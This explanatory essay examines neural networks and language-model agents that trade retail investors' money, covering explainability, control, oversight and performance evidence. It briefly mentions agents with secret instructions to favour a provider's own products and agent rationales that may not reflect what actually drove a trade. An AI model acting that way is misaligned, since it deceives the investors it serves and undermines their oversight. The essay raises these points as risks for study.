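# Explainability and Control of Neural-Network Investing by Retail Investors

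## Ways a neural network comes to invest a person's money

Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money without the staff, data or legal status of a professional. Some now let neural networks choose their stock trades, and some also let software place them. A neural network is a model that turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Its weights come from training on data, so no programmer writes the rule it follows.

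An investor with $10,000 in a brokerage account might get a notification that the account has sold all 20 of its shares in a carmaker, though the investor ordered no sale. A neural network gave the stock a low score based on its recent prices, and other software placed the sell order. The investor may want to know why the shares were sold, buy them back, or prevent another sale like it. How far they can do any of this depends first on who or what made the decision, and who or what placed the order.

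### Four arrangements

When a tool only suggests trades, the investor decides on each one and places the order. *The Agentic Broker*, a newsletter piece by thesynthesisai, puts the assistants that Schwab, Interactive Brokers and Fidelity were building close to this end of the range. They answer questions and summarize a portfolio, but the customer still places every trade. The carmaker sale could not have surprised an investor using such a tool, because the investor would have placed the order. However, an investor who approves every suggestion without thinking gives up more control than the tool requires.

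A managed service, often called a robo-adviser, takes over both jobs. The customer answers questions about income, goals and tolerance for loss. The firm then assigns a portfolio, usually of exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single stock), and keeps it in line with its targets. Betterment launched the first such service in 2010, and Wealthfront followed in 2011. Many robo-advisers follow fixed rules and use no neural network. A committee designs a few model portfolios, and a program restores the proportions when they drift. These automated trades are easy to explain. For example, if the target is 60 percent stocks, the rule might be to sell some when they reach 65 percent.

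An investor can also buy or rent an algorithm and run it in their own account. The algorithm's builder decides in advance how it will trade, and the software applies those decisions and sends the orders. Composer, which the financial company SoFi launched in June 2026, is close to this. SoFi (2026) describes a platform on which investors create, test and execute strategies in everyday language. The usual test is a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data. The Paypers' *SoFi acquires AI startup Composer to democratise trading strategies* adds that users have access to thousands of strategies from the platform's community. Composer's AI mostly helps investors turn an idea into a rule before trading starts, and the rule then runs as written. CFOtech US describes Composer as automating implementation and leaving judgment to the investor. A customer who buys a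 trained neural network, or subscribes to its buy and sell signals, gets nothing as readable as such a rule.

The newest arrangement connects the investor's brokerage account to a language-model agent, a program built on a large language model that reads information, makes decisions and acts through tools. In agentic trading, such an agent places orders in the investor's account, with or without approval of each order. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to agents that customers bring from elsewhere. These agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that links AI applications to outside tools and data. The customer moves money into a separate account, where the agent can trade without the customer's input on each order. In one of the company's examples, an agent checks a portfolio for too much exposure to one sector and then rebalances it.

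A single product can cover most of this range. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user could tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock. In that case, the person chooses the trade and the agent places it. The same user could also have an agent look for opportunities overnight, in which case the model picks the trades. If the investor turns on approval for every order, the agent only suggests trades and fills in the order form. The instruction and the approval setting therefore indicate who chose a trade much better than the label "AI agent" does.

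### The spread of agentic trading in 2026

US brokers have offered agentic trading to ordinary customers for less than a year. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches by Public on March 31, Robinhood on May 27, Coinbase (for cryptocurrency) on June 11 and Composer in late June, although Composer's product is closer to a purchased or self-written algorithm than to an agent. The products differ in what they allow an agent to do. Public (2026), for example, advertises agents that move money as well as trade.

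Robinhood's early versions suited people who already ran their own AI tools. On September 29 the company announced in-app agents that need no technical setup. According to Roberts, the customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English.

Robinhood has published the most useful adoption figures, and they show fast growth from almost nothing. The Information reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers, or about one account for every 400 customers. By late September, Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, roughly one in 190. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October 27 earnings call that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Customer assets on the whole platform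 were nearly $400 billion, according to the same call, so agents managed about 0.06% of them. That is about $1,700 for each of the 150,000 customers. Robinhood's managed portfolios held $1.6 billion for 285,000 customers in late April, or about $5,600 each, according to The Information.

An open account also doesn't prove that an agent is trading. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use agents mainly for research, and that others had agents compete with each other, or with the customers themselves, to see who did better. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood says that agents *use its tools* that often, which includes looking up prices. That is about 200 uses a day for each customer with an agentic account, which is plausible for look-ups but very hard to believe for trades.

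Other large firms have gone the opposite way, at least in part. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as the client, and that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have similar restrictions. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that one particular agent makes 30 to 50 attempts a week, and concluded that few clients want this. That is a tiny number for a firm of Schwab's size, but demand for agents is hard to measure at a firm that blocks them. Schwab has not ruled out agentic trading altogether. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited pilot in which traders connect one AI model through a channel that Schwab controls, and Wurster said that some clients already trade through language models. The brokers disagree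 mostly about who controls an agent's access. An agent with the client's password can do whatever the client can, but an MCP connection limits it to the tools the broker has built.

### How data become an order

A very small network is enough to show the steps. It has two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Momentum, *m*, measures how well a stock has done recently, and volatility, *v*, measures how sharply its price has been swinging. The network computes a score:

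f(m, v) = ReLU(m) − 3 ReLU(m + v − 1)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the nonlinear function in this network. It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The score is a forecast, in percent, of the stock's excess return over the next month, which is its return above what cash would earn. The system buys when the score is above 0.5, sells when it is below −0.5 and otherwise leaves the position alone.

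The formula has the same parts as a large network. Its middle layer has two units. One passes momentum through unchanged. The other acts as an alarm, staying at zero until momentum plus volatility exceeds 1 and rising after that. The output is momentum minus three times the alarm's value. The weights here are set by hand to keep the arithmetic easy. In a working system, a training program would start with arbitrary weights and adjust them over many past examples until the scores were as close as possible to the returns that followed.

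| Momentum *m* | Volatility *v* | Score *f* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 3 × 0 = 1 | buy |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 | hold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 3 × 1 = −2 | sell |
| 0 | 1 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | hold |

Strong momentum leads the network to buy a calm stock but sell a volatile one. Each extra 0.1 of momentum adds 0.1 to the score while the alarm is at zero, but subtracts 0.2 once the alarm is on. Whether momentum counts for or against a stock therefore depends on the stock's volatility. Volatility alone does not cause a sale, as the last row shows. The −2 comes from the two inputs together, and dividing responsibility between them requires a convention such as Shapley values, which average an input's added effect over every order in which the inputs can be introduced.

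To turn a forecast into a trade, the software needs a sizing rule that converts the score into a portfolio weight, which is the share of the account's value that a stock should make up. (These weights are unrelated to the weights inside the network.) Suppose the rule assigns 5 percent to any stock that crosses the buy line and zero to any stock that crosses the sell line. In the $10,000 account, the carmaker's score of 1 then sets a target of $500. The software compares the target with the current holding of zero and orders 20 shares at $25 each. Some weeks later, the carmaker's momentum is still at 1, but its price has begun to swing sharply, and volatility has gone from 0 to 1. The score drops to −2 and the target to zero, so the software sells the 20 shares and the investor gets a notification by phone.

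Working systems put more steps between the network's forecast and the order. Many use an optimizer, a program that sets all the portfolio weights at once and balances expected return against the risk of the whole account. Others skip trades too small to cover their costs. These later steps can cause a stock to be sold even when its forecast hasn't changed. If the investor's other holdings fell, for instance, that stock would make up a larger share of the account and might exceed a limit on single stocks. An accurate explanation of the network's forecast would then not include the reason for the sale.

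Fixed cutoffs also make some trades depend on small differences in the inputs. At full momentum, a volatility of 0.16 gives a score of 0.52 and a purchase, while a volatility of 0.17 gives a score of 0.49 and no trade.

### Thousands of inputs, retraining and language models

Nine numbers define the small network, six in the middle layer and three in the output, and several of them are zero. Anyone who has them can work out what the network will do for any input. It buys exactly when m is above 0.5 and 2m + 3v is below 2.5. It sells exactly when 2m + 3v is above 3.5, so the investor could check the carmaker sale by hand.

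A network with 1,000 inputs and a single middle layer of 100 units is still modest, but it contains 100,201 numbers. Its inputs form 499,500 pairs that might interact as momentum and volatility do, not counting larger groups. Each unit can be on or off, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own formula for the score. Every step is still ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can repeat the calculation for any trade. But a pair of inequalities can no longer summarize the calculation, and even the engineers who built the network have no short explanation of it.

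Retraining can also make an investor's knowledge of the system out of date. Markets change, so developers fit the network again on newer data. Suppose this moves the small network's weight on the alarm from −3 to −1. The carmaker at full momentum and full volatility now scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the system holds the stock. An investor who had correctly learned that the system sells a strong stock when volatility is high would now be wrong, and might see no change on the screen.

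Language-model agents differ even more from the two-input picture. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into four parts. Perception takes in prices, news and charts. Memory keeps past observations and results, reasoning proposes an action, and execution turns the action into an order within risk limits. The outcome then informs later decisions. An agent can also write an explanation of why it sold the carmaker's shares. The survey contrasts such agents with conventional machine-learning models for trading, which give a prediction but no chain of reasoning.

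That paragraph is a rationale, the reason a language model writes for its own decision. It is easier to read than 100,201 numbers, but it also comes from a neural network, and a much larger one. It is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the order, and a readable rationale may not. Xia and colleagues hold that faithful explanations require structured logs of decisions and must be firmly tied to what the agent observed.

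An agent also has no fixed set of inputs, unlike the small network, which responds to only two numbers. The agent's decision can depend on the wording of an instruction, a headline it happened to retrieve, or a note in its memory about last month's loss. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different trade on a second run. An agent can also change without retraining. The survey describes agents that adapt through examples and feedback in the model's prompt, through memory, and in some designs by rewriting their own strategy code.

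### Three causes of opacity

An investor may be unable to find out why their shares were sold because the provider withholds the information, the model is too complex, or the model has changed over time. The cause matters because fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Secrecy means that someone could explain the sale but does not. If a vendor keeps the small network's nine numbers on its own server, the customer sees only purchases and sales, so even this simple model is as opaque to the customer as the largest one. Vendors have a legitimate commercial reason for secrecy, since a trading strategy tends to lose its value once others copy it. Publishing the details would solve the problem, and so would inspection by someone who must keep them confidential.

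The larger network is so complex that a customer would hardly understand it better if the vendor published all 100,201 of its numbers. A simpler model can help, and so can a method that picks out the inputs that mattered most to one decision, though any such method leaves something out.

Even a complete and simple explanation goes out of date when the model or its inputs change. An investor who asks in June about a sale in March needs the March version of the model and the March inputs. The remedy is to keep a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, order and approvals behind a trade and which the agent cannot alter. The investor could then see what happened, though the record would not make a complex model simpler.

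With a fixed-rule robo-adviser, secrecy may be the only obstacle, and it is often a minor one. A connected agent usually presents all three obstacles, and it also divides the knowledge among several parties. The investor knows the instruction, the AI company holds the model, and the broker sees the orders. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, a customer could choose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Switching models replaces the decision-maker without changing the investor's instruction.

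### Explanation, disclosure and control

People often ask for "transparency" from an automated investment service, and the word blurs three different things.

An explanation is an account of why a system made a particular decision. For the carmaker, the explanation could be that volatility had risen to 1 while momentum was high, and that the system would have kept the shares if volatility had been 0.5 or lower. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system made a decision.

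Disclosure is the general information a provider gives customers about its service, such as the fact that a neural network selects the stocks, what the service costs and how it can lose money. An investor could read all of this and still not know why the service sold a carmaker's shares on a particular morning. Robinhood's warning that AI agents may behave in unexpected ways is disclosure, and it applies equally to every trade.

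Control is the power to set, limit, change and stop what the system does, and controllability is the degree to which a person has that power. The investor exercises much of this control beforehand by setting a mandate, which consists of the system's goals, permitted assets and risk limits. A mandate that ruled out carmakers would have prevented both the purchase and the sale. After the sale, the investor may be able to buy the shares back, require their own approval for future orders or disconnect the system.

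Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, an investor can disconnect an agent within seconds and never learn why it sold, or may know the exact formula that a managed service uses but be unable to change any of its weights.

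## Whether an investor needs to understand what is done with their money

### The case for accepting opacity

Most people who own shares through a managed fund could not explain why the manager bought any one of them, and they hired the manager so that they would not have to. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) compares this to medicine, where patients who know little about treatment choose a doctor they trust and follow the advice. Many savers know just as little about investing, and the paper argues that an adviser mainly gives them the confidence to take risks with money they would otherwise leave in the bank.

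The benefit is easy to calculate in their model. The investor values expected wealth minus a penalty of *a*/2 times its variance, where *a* measures how anxious they feel about taking risks with a particular manager. Suppose shares return R more than cash on average, with variance V, and the manager charges a fee F on the money in shares. The investor then does best by putting this fraction of their money into shares:

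x = (R − F) / (aV)

With R at 6 percent, F at 1 percent, V at 0.04 (a typical yearly swing of 20 percent) and *a* at 2.5, the fraction is 0.05 / 0.1, or one half. In a $10,000 account, $5,000 goes into shares and earns an average of $250 a year more than cash would, after a $50 fee. In the model, a person investing alone is infinitely anxious, and so buys no shares and forgoes the $250. No term in the formula depends on whether the investor understands the manager's method.

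Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants first played a game in which the amount a player gave back showed how trustworthy that player was. They then invested through managers and took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy ones, even when those managers charged more.

Defenders of opacity can also argue that adults consent to many things they don't understand, including medicines. An investor who learns just enough about a strategy to distrust it may switch it off after an ordinary loss and miss the recovery. Many people who invest without help also diversify badly, according to research that Gennaioli and colleagues cite. Insisting on a readable model also costs the investor money if an opaque one earns more.

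However, trust lowers *a* without changing V, so the investor feels less risk but still bears the same amount. An agent that writes calm, fluent reasons for its trades could have the same effect on its owner. Trust also costs investors money. Gennaioli and colleagues cite estimates that the average mutual fund trails passive investing by about 0.67 percentage points a year after fees.

Delegation also does not reliably protect people from their own mistakes. In the model, managers pander to clients by selling them the fashionable assets they already want, because the clients then invest more and pay higher fees. A language-model agent does not earn these fees, but it may still buy whatever has just gone up if its owner tells it to.

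### Fund managers and index funds

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and argue that critics demand more transparency from machines than people can provide. A fund manager who says they sold a carmaker's shares because of its weak profits may be wrong about their own reasons. One explanation for the double standard, from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

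Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but argues that they are opaque in a stable and fairly uniform way, while AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. This is a good reply in the case of investing. A client can watch for a human manager's familiar faults, such as pandering and high fees, but a network that its developer retrained last month may fail in a way nobody has seen. The reply is weaker for a network that has stayed the same through years of real trading, since people can learn how it behaves much as they learn how a manager behaves.

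A human manager also owes the client a fiduciary duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes this duty as forbidding a trusted person to profit at the client's expense without consent, with consequences for a breach. The duty is partly why clients can do without inspecting each decision. Someone with $10,000 in a mutual fund will probably never question its manager, but the manager knows that regulators, auditors and the fund's directors can.

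Whether anyone can do this for a neural network depends on the arrangement. If a robo-adviser uses a network to choose portfolios, the firm is still responsible for the service, and the comparison with a fund manager holds up fairly well. The comparison mostly fails when customers connect their own agents to a brokerage account. Robinhood tells customers that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents they bring. Customers assume all the risk of the agent's orders and have to make sure that it is working as intended. The AI company supplies a general-purpose model and may know nothing about the account, so nobody fills the fund manager's role.

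Opacity can also hide whose interests a system serves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favor certain sellers, even when others charge less. An investing agent could have similar instructions to favor its provider's own funds. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that trade secrecy claims can shield such self-serving choices. They add that firms can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including characteristics of its training data and patterns in its errors. They are concerned with duties to the public, but a paying customer has at least as good a claim to this information.

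Millions of people own index funds without knowing how the index works, but these funds aren't opaque. The rule and the list of companies are public, even where a committee uses some judgment in choosing them. If the index falls 10 percent, the fund should too, and a 15 percent fall means something has gone wrong. Index funds show that investors can ignore a method that anyone can check. The owner of a neural network that has lost 15 percent usually has no comparable benchmark, and can't easily tell bad luck from a broken system.

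### Consent and the risk of loss

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has to answer for the result because they knew they were relying on chance. They also knew the odds and the stakes. Similarly, medical trials can establish how often a drug works and what side effects it has before anyone knows how it works. In both cases, people consent to a known kind of risk without knowing the mechanism.

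An investor who connects an agent may know neither. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and lose the entire investment. Someone who accepts those risks has agreed to almost anything the agent might do. But a customer who moves $500 into a separate account, where the agent can only buy shares with the cash available, knows that they can lose at most $500. If they can afford to lose that money, they may not need to know anything more.

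This reasoning fails when the account can lose more than the customer put in. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that some complex options strategies can do this. The reasoning is also a poor basis for investing retirement savings, because a customer who is told "you could lose everything" still doesn't know how likely that is. Consent to one model's risks also doesn't carry over to the model that replaces it.

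Because the money is the investor's and they usually bear the loss alone, nobody else has much standing to insist that they understand the method. This is a good reason to let people choose an opaque system, but it does not justify refusing information to a customer who asks. Investors still have a reason to understand the system, because the companies that know most about it lose little when it fails and so have less reason to look for its faults.

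In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that opacity can harm people even when a system is reliable and fair, because it hides how they could change the outcome. The paper's main examples are life-changing decisions such as hiring and college admission. Investors are better placed than job applicants, since they can leave. But an investor who wants to keep the system and stop one habit, such as selling after a sharp fall, needs to know which setting or instruction would do it. This is a modest demand because, as Vaassen notes, people can know that a volume switch makes the sound louder without knowing anything about the electronics.

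### Strategies that nobody chose

Early trading programs followed rules that people had written. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, points out that machine-learning systems can find their own strategies, using data that human investors would not have thought relevant. A program might discover, for instance, that chief executives' tweets are more informative than annual reports. Neither the investor nor the programmer chose such a strategy, and they may have no way to defend it except by pointing to its past results.

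Good results can come from a bad rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a trading network trained on data from years of falling interest rates might learn to buy companies that benefit when rates fall, and its backtest would look like skill at picking companies. Human managers also mistake luck for skill, but they can at least state a theory for others to criticize.

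Svetlova nevertheless doubts that the remedy is to require individual users to know more and more. People deserve blame for ignorance only if they could have known better, and a user who makes an honest effort to understand a deep network may still fail. Some dangers also arise from the interaction of many systems. If many investors use the same model or data, their systems may all sell at once. If the owners then all use their kill switches, which immediately stop a system from placing orders, the sudden loss of buyers and sellers can add to the disruption.

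The losses can reach people who never invested, such as a Spanish farmer whose income suffers after a crash in New York and London. Explaining one investor's network would not reveal this danger, because it depends on the networks other investors use. Svetlova proposes that an intermediary, such as a professional association, study it. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is too little to destabilize the whole market, though agents built on the same few models could crowd into the same small stocks.

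### Mechanism, mandate, risks and conditions of failure

An investor can understand a system in several separate ways. They may know how it turns inputs into orders, or only what mandate they gave it. They may also have a fair idea of how much the account could lose and how often, or know the circumstances in which the strategy does badly.

The small network that sold the carmaker shows how much these can differ. Suppose it runs the whole $10,000 account, with $500 in each of 20 stocks, and every stock drops by a fifth in one week. Volatility jumps to 1, but momentum, if measured over many months, might slip only to 0.8. Each stock's score is then 0.8 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.6, so the network sells everything for $8,000. If prices recover the following week, an investor who had held on would be back at $10,000, but this account stays at $8,000 because the network won't buy again until volatility falls.

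One sentence would have been enough to warn the investor that the system sells after sharp falls and misses quick recoveries. They would not have needed any of the network's nine numbers, and someone could memorize all nine without noticing the danger.

However, somebody had to work out that sentence, and here they derived it from the mechanism. Developers of a large network have to search for failures by running the model through many kinds of market, and they will miss some. The investor therefore doesn't need to understand the mechanism if other people have examined it, or if a long record shows how the system behaves. If neither is true, nobody can tell the investor much about the risks.

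### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners wanted people to remain responsible for the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

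A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, meaning that it would have acted differently had they been different. Suppose an investor now needs the money for a house deposit in six months. A robo-adviser would usually move to safer assets if the investor updated the questionnaire. A purchased momentum algorithm would carry on as before. A language-model agent could receive this information in a single typed sentence, which makes it more responsive than either. But the condition also requires that people can demonstrate and verify this responsiveness, which is hard when the agent might act differently on a second run.

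Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the further difficulty that reasons do not always favor one action. An investor who wants both growth and safety has given the system reasons both to sell the carmaker and to keep it, so neither choice clearly fails to track the investor's reasons. Such a loose instruction leaves the system free to do almost anything.

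Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognize that others can rightly hold them responsible for it. Being present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has no meaningful control. Control can come from good decisions made earlier, so a person does not have to approve every action.

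Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A connected brokerage agent could easily produce the same gap. The AI company knows more about the model's weaknesses than the customer, who may think the model is better at investing than it is. The broker's terms make the customer responsible, but agreeing to them does not give the customer the missing knowledge. The two philosophers also argue that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check a system, so a company that tells customers to monitor their agents should give them practical means to do it.

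The stakes are lower with a brokerage account than with a weapon, so it would be unreasonable to demand as much understanding from an investor. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether the responsible person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. For an investor, a sensible minimum seems to be knowing how the system typically behaves and the main conditions under which it fails.

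### Four tests of oversight

These conditions can be adapted into four tests for a private investor. The investor should be able to state the mandate, notice departures from it, limit or stop the system in time, and get an answer and redress afterwards. None of these tests requires the investor to understand how the network works.

A mandate passes the first test if another person could use it to tell whether a trade broke the rules. "Grow my savings sensibly" fails, because nearly any trade would fit. "Shares only, no borrowing, at most 5 percent in one company, and no purchases once the account is 15 percent below its peak" passes, and it rules out many bad trades even though it doesn't identify the best one.

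An investor needs more than a list of trades to notice that an agent has departed from what they intended. Robinhood sends a notification for each trade, but a customer could read them all and still miss that the agent has put 30 percent of the account into chipmakers by buying six companies at 5 percent each. If the investor meant to avoid such a concentration, something has to add up the positions and compare the total with a limit on the whole sector.

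Whether an investor can stop a system in time depends on how fast it can lose money. Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap, but also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". If an agent can lose 10 percent of an account in four minutes and its owner checks the phone once an hour, the owner will disconnect it too late. A limit that blocks the order before it executes could still prevent the loss. Limits set in advance also partly address the worry that investors will interfere, since an investor who tends to panic can choose limits while calm and then leave the system alone.

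The fourth test is whether someone can establish what happened and put right any wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) states that someone other than the decision-maker must be able to trace a financial decision to the evidence available at the time. An agent's own rationale cannot meet this standard by itself. Robinhood says that its support staff can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did, and can help to resolve disputes. That may establish what happened, but the company also says it is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. Investors bear the loss when a trade stays within the mandate and the market falls, as with any other investment, but they need someone to be accountable when the system breaks the mandate.

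## What investors gain by accepting an opaque model

Investors usually accept an opaque model because they expect it to earn more than a readable one. If it does, an investor who insists on knowing why the system sold a stock gives up some returns. Neural networks have beaten simple models on historical data, but much of their advantage comes from trades that a private investor can't make, or can't make cheaply.

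### Neural networks and simpler models on the same data

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) compared 13 forecasting models on nearly 30,000 US stocks. Twelve of the models received 920 inputs per stock, built from 94 company characteristics, eight measures of the economy and 74 industry labels. The other was a linear model with three inputs. The researchers reserved the last 30 years of data, 1987 to 2016, for testing and refitted the models once a year during the test.

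They measured accuracy with an out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

Here r is a stock's monthly return above cash and r̂ is the forecast. Forecasting zero for every stock gives an R² of zero, and perfect forecasts give 1. Good scores in this field are tiny. Suppose a stock rises or falls by 10 percent every month, and rises in 52 months out of 100. Its average return is 0.4 percent, and a model that always forecasts 0.4 percent has an R² of 0.16 percent. If it rises in 53 months instead, the best constant forecast is 0.6 percent and R² is 0.36 percent.

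The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk by dividing the average return above cash by the volatility of returns, usually on a yearly basis. Buying and holding the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 over the test period.

| Model | R², all stocks (%) | R², largest 1,000 (%) | Sharpe, long-short | Sharpe, top tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 inputs | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
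| Linear, penalized (elastic net) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Additive, with curves | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Neural network, 4 layers | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.81 |

The networks forecast best, but adding a fourth or fifth layer did not improve R². An ordinary linear model with all 920 inputs had an R² of −3.46 percent, much worse than forecasting zero, because it fitted the noise in the training data. The networks' lead over the penalized linear model was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

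The long-short column describes a portfolio that buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest, which means borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The four-layer network's long-short portfolio has more than twice the Sharpe ratio of the three-input model's. Results like this are the main evidence that investors gain by using an opaque model.

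The last column applies to investors who only buy shares. The network scores 0.81 there, and the model with three well-known inputs (company size, the ratio of book value to price, and momentum) scores 0.79. The network's top-ranked stocks returned more, at 1.75 percent a month against 1.34 percent, but their returns also varied more, so the three-input model did almost as well for the risk taken. About 70 percent of the network's extra long-short return came from the stocks it sold short, and investors who only buy shares would not earn that part. The three-input model benefits from hindsight, though, because the researchers chose inputs that earlier work had found to be reliable.

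### Trading costs and small stocks

These Sharpe ratios exclude trading costs. The network's long-short portfolio turned over 127 percent of its value a month, compared with 58 percent for the three-input model. Trading costs of 0.2 percent of the amount traded would reduce the network's monthly return by about 0.25 percentage points and the simpler model's by about 0.12.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that deep-learning strategies earn much of their profit in stocks that are hard to trade and at times when markets are volatile. CUHK Business School, where Cheng works, reports figures from a prepublication version of the study. Excluding microcaps, the shares of the smallest companies, reduced the payoff by 62 percent. Excluding companies without a credit rating reduced it by 68 percent, and excluding distressed companies around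 the time of a downgrade reduced it by 80 percent. Gu and colleagues found a smaller effect on a different measure. With all stocks weighted equally, their network's long-short Sharpe ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.69 when they excluded the smallest companies.

Someone with $10,000 can buy $500 of a microcap more easily than a fund can buy $5 million of it, so small stocks are not entirely out of reach. But the investor still pays the gap between the buying and selling price, which is usually wide for such stocks. Cheng told finews.asia that an average investor would struggle to beat the market meaningfully after these costs. But the published study also found that the signals were profitable for investors who don't short stocks, still worked in recent years, and carried little downside risk.

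Developers can also design models to reduce trading costs. Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*, summarizes a study by Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz, who tested models on US stocks from 1963 to 2021. They excluded microcaps and used only predictors already published at the time. Strategies that took trading costs into account when choosing trades cut those costs by 66 to 72 percent. Even so, the average return fell from about 1.45 percent a month before costs to 0.79 percent after.

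### The dispute over complexity

In 2024, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou made a bolder claim for opaque models. They argued that forecasts of the whole stock market keep improving as a model gains parameters, even when it has far more parameters than observations, and called this the "virtue of complexity". Statisticians traditionally warn against such models because they can fit every past return exactly, including the noise. The argument for them is that a richer model can get closer to the unknown true relationship, while a penalty on large weights limits the damage from noise.

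Their model mixes standard economic predictors in random proportions, passes each mixture through a sine or cosine, and learns a weight for each resulting feature. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows their procedure closely, uses 600 of these features and 12 months of returns, or 50 features per monthly return.

Stefan Nagel objected in 2025 that with so little data, the forecast becomes an average of the past year's returns, weighted toward recent months. That is a momentum strategy, which can be written in one line, and Nagel argued that the model did well because momentum happened to work in that period. Kelly and Malamud defended their position the same year.

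Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, take the critics' side. The original model had no intercept, the constant term that lets a forecast start from the average past return. When they added one, the complex model with a strong penalty simply tracked that average, and the version with almost no penalty did worse than the average. They also point out that counting features is a poor way to measure complexity, and use this instead:

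effective parameters = 1 + Σ d² / (d² + z)

Here z is the size of the penalty, and each d² measures how much one combination of features varies. With no penalty, every term in the sum equals 1, so a model with 15 features has 16 effective parameters. With a very large penalty, the terms shrink to nearly zero, and a model with 1,000 features has only one effective parameter, the average past return.

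Guo and colleagues prove that the best complex model reduces to the historical average if the predictors contain no information. This doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the predictors contain any information. Their resampling test is better evidence, because models trained on the real predictors did not do significantly better than models trained on randomly resampled ones that could not predict anything.

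The dispute concerns forecasts of one market index, made by models trained on one return a month, so it doesn't overturn the results for individual stocks, where researchers have far more data. But it gives investors a reason to ignore a vendor who advertises the number of parameters in a model, because a strategy with thousands of parameters may do no more than a moving average could.

### Language models that remember the test

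Backtests have an extra problem when a language model makes the trades. Suppose a developer tests an agent as if it were January 2023, supplying only the prices and news available that month. If the model's training text runs to the end of 2023, it includes reports of Nvidia's huge rise that year. Those reports can lead the model to buy Nvidia, and it can then write a sensible rationale based on the January news.

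*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. It tested five published agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks, all using GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The tests compared the second and third quarters of 2021, before the cutoff, with the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose between 13 and 14 percent in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the later one. QuantAgent had the smallest drop in Sharpe ratio and FinCON the largest.

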